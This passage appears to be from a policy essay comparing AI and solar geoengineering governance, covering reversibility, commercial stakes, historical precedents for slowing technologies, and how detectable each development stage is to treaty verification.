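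How easily each technology can be reversed depends on its stage. Particles in the stratosphere fall out within a year or two, while published model weights may remain in circulation indefinitely. A developer can delete an unreleased model if nobody has stolen a copy. Solar geoengineering becomes harder to stop after decades of use, because a sudden halt would cause rapid warming, known as termination shock. Baum worries that a war or pandemic could interrupt the injections and so cause a second disaster. Businesses that depended on an AI model would also suffer if a regulator withdrew it, but most could fall back on other models or older methods. For AI, irreparable damage may come on the first day of publication, so the rule has to apply before then.

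The two technologies differ even more in commercial value. Companies already sell AI to millions of customers, and Baum notes that general AI might need only ordinary computing technology, which is of growing economic importance. Giving up that technology would be a large sacrifice. Solar geoengineering has no customers except the buyers of a few cooling credits, and its investors are betting that governments will pay later. Halting solar geoengineering research would therefore cost the world economy almost nothing today, whereas a broad halt on AI training would affect the business plans of some of the world's largest companies.

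Supporters of restraint in AI can point to precedents. Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for the sake of safety, including nuclear energy, medical research and geoengineering itself, according to Matuschak's notes on the essay. Nuclear energy is a better example for her purpose than geoengineering, because governments restricted it when there was already an industry to object, while hardly anyone was making money from geoengineering. The Centre for Future Generations thinks that Europe learned from AI what happens when rules lag behind private investment, and should act before solar geoengineering becomes a market.

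In solar geoengineering, the stage that could do the most harm, large-scale injection, is also the easiest to detect. AI is nearly the opposite. A general release is public, and the largest training runs leave traces in chip orders and electricity demand, but internal use is the hardest stage to detect because an employee asking a model to design its successor looks from outside like any other computing. Members of a treaty could discover a forbidden release within hours but miss forbidden internal use for years, unless they had inspectors inside the companies.
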